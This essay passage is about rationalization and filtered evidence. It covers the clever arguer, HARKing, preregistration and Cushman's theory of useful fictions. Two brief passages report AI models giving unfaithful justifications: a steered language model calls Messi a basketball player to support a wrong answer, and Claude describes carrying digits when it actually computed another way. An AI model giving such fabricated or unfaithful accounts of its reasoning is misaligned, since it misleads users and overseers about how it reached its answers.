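To estimate b, you can ask for an argument for the opposite conclusion and see how good it is. In a similar test, Evans and Wason gave people different solutions to the card puzzle, and people confidently justified whichever one they received. So b is about as high as a for a listener who accepts any confident explanation, but lower for one who checks. When researchers steered a small language model towards a wrong answer, it supported the answer by calling Lionel Messi a basketball player, which anyone who follows football would know is false.

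The number of arguments the speaker tried also matters. Suppose a bad argument for a false claim has a 5% chance of seeming sound to you. If the speaker tries 20 such arguments, and their chances are independent, at least one will seem sound with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Suppose also that each argument would have a 60% chance of seeming sound if the claim were true. Success on a single attempt would then raise a 50% probability that the claim is true to 92%, but at least one success in 20 attempts would raise it only to 61%. You see the same argument in both cases, so you can't tell from reading it which figure applies.

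*The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves that in statistical studies, as researchers try more ways of analysing their data, the ratio of true positives to false positives approaches 1 and a positive result no longer provides evidence. Searching for a proof is much safer. If a bad proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the check, 20 attempts raise the chance of accepting one to only about 20 in a million.

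### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* gives an extreme case. An auctioneer is selling two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs are evidence of which one it is. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B pays more. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Above it, he lists every sign in favour of box B and leaves out every sign in favour of box A.

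Yudkowsky compares the paid arguer with a curious person who lists all the signs first and then writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. She would have written a different number if the signs had been different, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion. His conclusion therefore shows only who paid him, and the arguments he adds afterward cannot make it more likely to be right.

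This is correct about the bottom line, but a listener can still learn from the rest of the page. If he didn't know about the blue stamp, he now has a reason to favour box B. *Explanation vs Rationalization* adds that the quality of the whole case is also evidence. If the arguer worked hard and his case is still weak, there are probably few good reasons to favour box B. If he quickly produced a much better case than the listener expected, that counts in favour of box B.

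A list like his is *filtered evidence*, meaning evidence that someone selected because it favours one conclusion. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky explains that when someone tells you a fact, you should take into account both the fact and that this speaker chose to mention it.

He illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Yudkowsky says that the answer could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. We can work it out for three possible rules:

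| The speaker's rule | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Choose three flips in advance and report them, whatever they are | 89% |
| Report three heads, chosen at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head and no tails | 6% |

Under the last rule, the other seven flips must have been tails, so a report that mentions only heads is strong evidence for the coin that favors tails. Under the middle rule, the speaker could have made a report like this 99.7% of the time with the coin that favors heads (a) and 70% of the time with the coin that favors tails (b).

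A second advocate can supply what the first leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks that when there are only two boxes, two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious person, and that courts rely on much the same idea. Adding a second advocate works less well when a question has many sides and some have no advocate.

He also warns against dismissing an argument just because the person making it is biased. If you know a subject well and have taken a side, you have probably heard the best evidence for your view. An opponent's one-sided argument then gives you no reason to think there is more evidence for your side, and you still have to account for the facts it presents.

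### Hypotheses formed after the results

Scientists have often accused one another of misdescribing where their ideas came from. Medawar (1964), a Nobel laureate in medicine, argued in the BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* that the scientific paper is a fraud because it misrepresents the thinking behind the work, even though its facts are usually right. He said that authors pretend in the results section to have had no expectations, and then pretend in the discussion to wonder for the first time whether the results mean anything.

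Medawar argued that scientists start with a guess, and that the guess determines which experiments they do and which observations they count as relevant. He wanted papers to put the discussion first and scientists to admit that their hypotheses come from imagination.

A paper can leave out the guess that led to its hypothesis without weakening the evidence, because an experiment that could have refuted the hypothesis tests it regardless of where the hypothesis came from. But if the author also used the guess to choose which observations to include, a reader who doesn't know about the guess can't tell how the author filtered them.

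Medawar described scientists who start with a hypothesis and write as if they had none. The social psychologist Norbert Kerr described the opposite pretence, in which scientists form a hypothesis after seeing the results and write as if they had held it from the start. He named this *HARKing* (1998), for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Medawar's remedy wouldn't prevent it, since readers of a paper that opens with a hypothesis can't tell when the author thought of it. Murphy and Aguinis (2019) report that in several studies at least 30% of researchers admitted to HARKing.

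Kerr listed twelve possible costs, including building theories on chance results and failing to tell other scientists what didn't work. He conceded that it was an open question whether the costs exceed the benefits.

Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, makes a strong case that the timing of a hypothesis doesn't matter. He imagines a researcher who randomly assigns some students to eat an apple every day for a week and others to eat none. She measures many outcomes and finds that the apple eaters' mood improved. She then searches the literature and learns that vitamin C should improve mood and that apples are rich in it. She writes up the hypothesis as if she had predicted the result.

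Rubin points out that readers can judge how plausible the vitamin C argument makes the hypothesis without counting the new result, and then add the result as further evidence. They don't need to know when the researcher thought of the argument. Kerr had considered this defence but doubted that people who already know a result can judge how likely it used to seem. Rubin replies that hindsight may affect the researcher's private feelings, but readers can inspect her published reasons.

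Rubin is right about readers who know all the relevant literature, but most readers know only what the paper cites. If the apple eaters' mood had got worse, the researcher might have found a theory about sugar instead, and readers would have heard nothing about vitamin C. Rubin says readers would notice a poor theory, but a theory can look good because nobody has mentioned its rivals.

Mohseni, in *HARKing*, a later paper with the same main title as Kerr's, shows that the danger isn't quite what it seems. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses therefore has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. It doesn't follow that 64% of HARKed findings are false. If a proportion π of the hypotheses are true, and a test detects a true one with probability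 p, then the share of significant findings that are false is

0.05(1 − π) / (0.05(1 − π) + pπ)

This formula doesn't include the number of hypotheses tested. Someone who tests 20 gets more false findings than someone who tests one, but also proportionally more true findings. If she reports only the most significant result, she will be right more often than someone who picked one hypothesis at random beforehand. This differs from the friend with 20 arguments because those arguments all supported the same claim, whereas each hypothesis here has to pass its own test.

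HARKing makes findings less reliable when the hypotheses researchers would have predicted are more likely to be true than the ones they find by searching. Suppose that half of the predicted hypotheses are true, that only a tenth of those found by searching are, and that tests detect true ones 80% of the time. Then about 6% of significant findings that were predicted are false, compared with 36% of HARKed ones. A reader who mistakes a HARKed finding for a predicted one will trust it far too much. But if researchers' predictions in a field are worse than chance, Mohseni's model implies that HARKing would make findings more reliable.

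### What preregistration repairs

Researchers who preregister a study publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting any data. Readers can then tell which hypotheses came first, and if the researchers keep to one planned analysis, they get only one try. *The Certainty Bound* proves that perfect compliance returns the rate of false positives to its intended level. Employers use the same idea when they fix their criteria before seeing any applicants.

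*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which preregistered research tended to report smaller effects and more null results. The difference was large in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. *Study preregistration* reports that results supported 16% of hypotheses in studies listed on the field's only registry, compared with 46.6% in unregistered studies from the same period. Researchers chose whether to register, so part of the gap may reflect who they were and what they tested.

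Many researchers don't keep to their preregistered plans. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that more than two-thirds of preregistered articles in sports science reported hypotheses that weren't in the registration. It also cites a study of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one. In a sample of 201 preregistered articles, only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration in their reports.

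A researcher may have good reason to depart from a plan, such as discovering that one of her assumptions was false. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* notes that such changes can improve a study, as long as the researchers report them. In its small sample, only 28% of papers either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

A stronger version is the *registered report*, which *How can we make sound replication decisions?* recommends for testing theories. Reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Supporters and opponents of a theory can agree in advance on what would count as a fair test, which makes it harder for either side to find fault with the method only after seeing the result, as people did with the studies of day care.

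More than 50 methodologists have proposed a different remedy, lowering the significance threshold for new discoveries from 5% to 0.5%. Mohseni shows how this could increase the share of false findings. If researchers test their best hypothesis first and search through the others only when it fails, a stricter threshold makes that first test fail more often, so they search more often among hypotheses that are less likely to be true.

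Preregistration can't fix a badly designed study. Suppose people who eat apples also exercise more, and exercise improves mood. A large enough survey will find that apple eaters are happier even if apples have no effect on mood, and registering the survey in advance won't change that. A registration also doesn't explain why the researcher believed her hypothesis. She may have registered the same plan whether she got the hypothesis from a good theory or from a dream.

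Discouraging scientists from looking for unexpected patterns would also be a mistake. Mohseni points out that scientists who test only predictions will miss some true hypotheses. In an early search for cancer drugs, missing a true hypothesis may be worse than following up a few false leads, provided the researchers say openly that they formed the hypothesis after seeing the data. In the final trial before a drug goes on sale, avoiding a false positive is more important.

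### Learning from habit and instinct

Cushman thinks that people can learn something true by inventing reasons for what they have done. His argument runs as follows:

1. Instincts, habits and social norms influence what people do without any reasoning about the consequences.
2. Natural selection, experience and cultural change have made these influences useful on the whole.
3. An action they produce therefore carries information about the world.
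4. A person who works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, and then adopts them, can use that information in later reasoning.

Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one by instinct. She asks herself why and concludes that snakes are dangerous. She didn't hold this belief when she recoiled, so it is false as an account of her motives. But many snakes are venomous, and she can now warn her children. Cushman calls such an account a "useful fiction".

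She could also have explained her reaction by supposing that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman compares the choice between explanations to Bayesian inference:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The belief that snakes bite and the belief that they shoot crossbows would both explain recoiling, so the first factor doesn't separate them. The second factor favors the belief that they bite, because she already knows that animals can't use crossbows.

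His example of a norm comes from Fiji, where a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, but most mothers obey without knowing exactly why. A mother who decides the food must be dangerous may also keep it away from sick people, which the taboo doesn't require. But the taboo also covers some harmless species, and she will probably come to believe those are dangerous too.

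Cushman admits that rationalizing would do harm if our actions came only from sound reasoning and from mistakes. Someone who wants a biscuit and knows the biscuits are in the kitchen, but absent-mindedly walks into the living room, shouldn't conclude that the biscuits are there. Rationalizing helps only if useful habits and instincts influence our actions often enough to outweigh such slips.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article with 26 commentaries, several of which challenge it. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* objects that he overlooks the scope and harms of rationalization. In Dana's case, an urge to hold on to money may well be useful to her, but that doesn't make it true that the seller deserved to lose the extra change she kept. Natural selection favours whatever helps people survive and have children, and a belief can do that without being true or fair.

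Another commentary, *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, proposes that people rationalize mainly to manage their reputations. If they pick the reasons that make them look good, those reasons will reflect what their audience admires more than what can be learned from their instincts. Cushman accepts that people rationalize partly to persuade others, and sees this as compatible with his own account. *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* suggests that someone who comes to believe her own stated reason will probably act the same way next time, which makes her easier to deal with even if the belief is false.

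An experiment that Cushman cites poses a difficulty for his account. Researchers tricked people into thinking they had made an unconscious choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. They hadn't chosen anything, so there was no information to extract. Cushman can reply that a process which usually helps can still go wrong in a laboratory, just as a useful fear of snakes can be triggered by a rubber one.

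He leaves for later work the more important question of how the mind decides what to believe when habit and existing knowledge conflict. That is when we most need to know whether to trust a habit. In Bayesian terms, the action is the evidence, and its strength depends on how much more likely the person was to act that way if the belief is true than if it is false. Explaining the action afterwards helps the person use that evidence but doesn't add to it. The habitual driver's turn suggests that the ring road has usually been quicker, but it isn't evidence about tonight's roadworks.

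### What a sound argument leaves out

*Explanation vs Rationalization* argues that it would be too strict to require people to give only the reasoning that first convinced them, even though this would avoid these problems. A teacher should give the clearest explanation she knows, even if she learned the subject from a worse one. But even when the better argument is sound, people who hear only that argument can miss things they would have wanted to know.

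People who hear only a reconstructed justification don't learn how reliable the original hunch was. Suppose an interior designer's hunches are right nine times out of ten, and she then finds an argument of a kind she would find 95% of the time when she is right and 85% of the time when she is wrong. The hunch alone gives a 90% chance that she is right, and the argument raises it to 91%. A client who hears only the argument and starts from even odds would put the chance at 53%. The weaker the argument, the more we need to know about the judgement behind it. If the argument is a checked proof, the record of the person's hunches hardly matters.

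The hunch may also be useful to other people working on the problem. A mathematician commenting on *Explanation vs Rationalization* described repeatedly spending days or even months on calculations before asking, "why do I believe this in the first place?" The answer often suggested an easier approach. A finished proof doesn't include that original reason, which someone trying to prove a related result might need.

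Failed attempts disappear too, unless someone records them, as Parnas and Clements advised. Rubin thinks peer review and public data reduce this problem, because reviewers can suggest missing hypotheses and readers can test their own. That works when the data exist and the researchers share them. If a laboratory tries four methods that fail and publishes only the fifth, nobody outside it can analyse the other four, and another laboratory may waste a year on one of them.

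A sound justification can also mislead us about where the reasoning that reached the conclusion will fail. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which would lead a tester to look for carrying mistakes. But Claude had combined an estimate of the total with the last digit, so the tester should also look for sums where the estimate is too rough.

Yudkowsky describes a driver whose brakes squeal and who doesn't want to pay for new ones. He looks for reasons to think the car is fine, but he is actually following the rule "Never repair anything expensive." Suppose he finds a good reason this time, and a mechanic confirms that the noise is harmless. His argument was sound, but he will follow the same rule when the brakes are worn out.
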